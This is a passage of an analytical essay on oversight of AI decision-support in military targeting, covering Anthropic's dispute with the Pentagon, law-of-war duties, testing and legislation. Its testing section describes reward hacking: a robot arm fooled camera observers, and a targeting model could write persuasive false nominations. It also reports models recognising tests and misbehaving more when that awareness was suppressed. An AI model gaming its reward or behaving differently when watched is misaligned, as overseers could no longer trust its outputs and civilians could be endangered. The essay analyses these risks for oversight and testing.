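Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote off switch. The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

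Both courts seem to be right about the technology. A delivered model stays as it is, as Lin found, and a military that wants to keep up with its rivals will soon need another. But OpenAI, Google and xAI also shape their models every time they train one. According to the majority, Anthropic differed because it refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the judges' argument from the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon still gave it a contract in July 2025 and acted only when the negotiations failed. That is a fair answer to the claim of retaliation, though it doesn't explain why officials needed a national-security label when they could have ended the contract.

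Under the majority's reading, a supplier that restricts its model because the model makes too many mistakes falls under the same definition as one that does so for political reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, a company with doubts about its model has a strong reason not to disclose them, and the military could lose warnings from the people who know the model's faults best.

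The argument for letting the Pentagon decide is that it cannot make plans that depend on a supplier who might object. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the Pentagon in court, stresses the "operational uncertainty" created when the vendor of a vital system keeps control over lawful uses. This would be a serious problem if a vendor changed its mind in the middle of a war, but it is a weaker objection to limits that were in the contract from the start.

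Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough to run a weapon. Katsas left it to the President and the defence secretary to weigh the risks. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, according to an account that the government did not dispute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast,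 and the exclusion stands until the court acts.

### The military

The military knows what a mission requires and the consequences of a delay. It can test a model on secret intelligence with its own staff, which no supplier can do, and compare the results with what those staff achieve unaided. Its commanders also answer to elected leaders. Lin's order shows that evaluators already give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. The public doesn't know the results, or whether there is a pass mark.

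The main weakness of letting the military decide is that it is judging tools it has already chosen to adopt quickly. Its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Testing the Limits*, an article by Shoker and Dorsey on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, whose staff might object, shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon told Congress that the centre had added information about civilians to Maven and developed an AI assistant, and that these cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures the speed of validation, not its accuracy.

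International law imposes some checks on the military's judgement. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews of weapons since 1974. The reviewing lawyers ask, among other things, whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target or it is indiscriminate by nature.

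That test has no minimum accuracy rate. A missile that misses one time in five can pass, and a program that mislabels one truck in five presumably could too, if operators know its limits and use it accordingly.

It is also disputed whether the review has to cover software that only recommends targets. Maven is arguably a means or method of warfare, since it affects how forces choose what to attack. American policy refers to weapons and weapon systems, which makes planning software easier to leave out. States seldom publish these reviews, so the Pentagon may have reviewed Maven anyway. A single review would soon be out of date, because a new model can replace the old one within months and make different mistakes.

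The duty to take precautions in attack applies more directly to decision support. Under Article 57 of the same treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this binding on all states, and the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Because the duty falls on the people who plan or decide on the attack, they cannot hand it over to a program.

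This rule sets no accuracy threshold either. An officer could lawfully use a mediocre model if analysts checked every nomination against fresh images, and could break the law by ignoring a warning, even if the model was excellent. The rule on doubt comes closest to a threshold. Since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets, but it does not specify how strong that information must be.

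Shoker and Dorsey argue that better technology can raise the legal standard, because it makes more precautions feasible. This seems right. If software can compare a building with last month's photograph in a minute, a commander will struggle to claim there was no time to look. On that view, the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike make the commanders' position worse. But investigators apply the duty to take feasible precautions mostly after an attack, and only to the individual strikes they examine. That duty is very little help to a procurement officer deciding whether to buy a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time.

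### Testing before deployment

Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, want to reverse the burden of proof, which now falls on critics to find evidence of harm after the fact. They would make states show, before deploying a system, that it can operate within the law of war. The process would involve independent auditors and enough disclosure for the public to judge.

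The trial would test the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work as well as the model, because a model that does well on fixed questions may do badly when officers have seconds to read its answers. Developers' own tests mostly compare models with their competitors' or look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover the law of war.

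The article doesn't propose a pass mark or describe a particular experiment, which leaves the hardest part undone. One practical experiment would test a working targeting cell at wartime speed on files with known errors, once with the model and once without it. This would show whether the model makes the final target list better or worse, which a multiple-choice test such as ARMOR cannot do. The experiment would be expensive, and somebody would have to repeat it for each major new model.

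CNAS is concerned about misalignment, a fault that such a trial might miss. A model is misaligned if it has learned to pursue something other than what its developers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects by rewarding it when people watching through a camera thought it had succeeded. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it was grasping. A targeting model rewarded when officers approved its nominations could similarly learn to write persuasive files instead of accurate ones. More capable versions would then be better at getting false nominations approved.

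Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good score from a model that has done so is weak evidence of how it would behave in war. On some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to that awareness, the model misbehaved more. Both models date from 2025, and little research has examined whether military settings make such behaviour more or less likely.

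CNAS therefore recommends test environments that closely copy real national-security systems. It also proposes exercises in which testers play the part of a model working against its operators. In targeting, the testers could make false nominations as persuasive as possible and see whether anyone stopped them. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for lethal use, because a reviewer who misses a planted nomination would probably also miss one caused by a hallucination or a stale database entry.

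The paper also proposes outside evaluators and at least two independent suppliers, so that one company's model can check another's. Having two suppliers would make the military less dependent on any one developer. But checking one model against another would miss some errors, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### Legislatures and courts

A legislature can set one standard for every supplier, so the military cannot avoid it by switching to a more accommodating company. It can also demand figures the Pentagon would rather not publish, and fund testers who don't work for the commanders using the software. How much risk to civilians a country will accept is a political choice, and voters elect legislators to make such choices.

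According to CNAS, Congress used the defence policy act for 2026 to require the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. Another section requires the intelligence agencies to establish tests for models before buying them, including commercial models for classified networks. These provisions are about AI models in general, so they should apply to the language tools in Maven, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover. But the Pentagon writes its own framework, and the CNAS paper mentions no minimum accuracy.

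The House proposal for guidelines on software that recommends targets would go further, though it too would leave the wording to the Pentagon, and it appears to be only a proposal so far. Lawmakers were still weighing additions to the next annual defence bill on 3 December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, so the final text could change.

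Laws in this field also go out of date. The two supply-chain statutes at issue in Anthropic's cases date from 2010 and 2018, before language models had any part in targeting. Judges disagree about whether rules against sabotage apply to an American company that openly refuses a contract term.

Courts were too slow to affect the main campaign in Iran, as the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* show. Anthropic went to the appeals court on 9 March. On 8 April, just after the 38 days of intensive strikes, the court declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, partly because it did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. Its full ruling came more than five months later, by which time Maven no longer used Claude. Judges can also answer only the questions brought to them. Anthropic sued over its own treatment, so nobody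 asked either court how many civilians a targeting system may endanger.

Much of what the public knows about Claude on classified networks, including who tests it and what Anthropic can see, comes from sworn evidence in Lin's case.

### International rules

Every country that uses AI in targeting can say that its rivals will not wait for better tests. An international rule could address that argument by slowing everyone down together, but it would work only if the rivals agreed to it and believed that the others were complying. Compliance would be harder to check than with a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because it is very hard to tell how carefully an officer has read a file.

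On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because the text is meant to address autonomous weapons, it probably won't cover software that recommends targets to a person unless the negotiators widen its scope.

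The presidents of the United States and China discussed military AI in Shenzhen the same month. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That wording is broad enough to cover decision support, but the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. Requiring only that humans be "involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender's list was involved in the decision. The American and Israeli militaries already claim to meet that standard.
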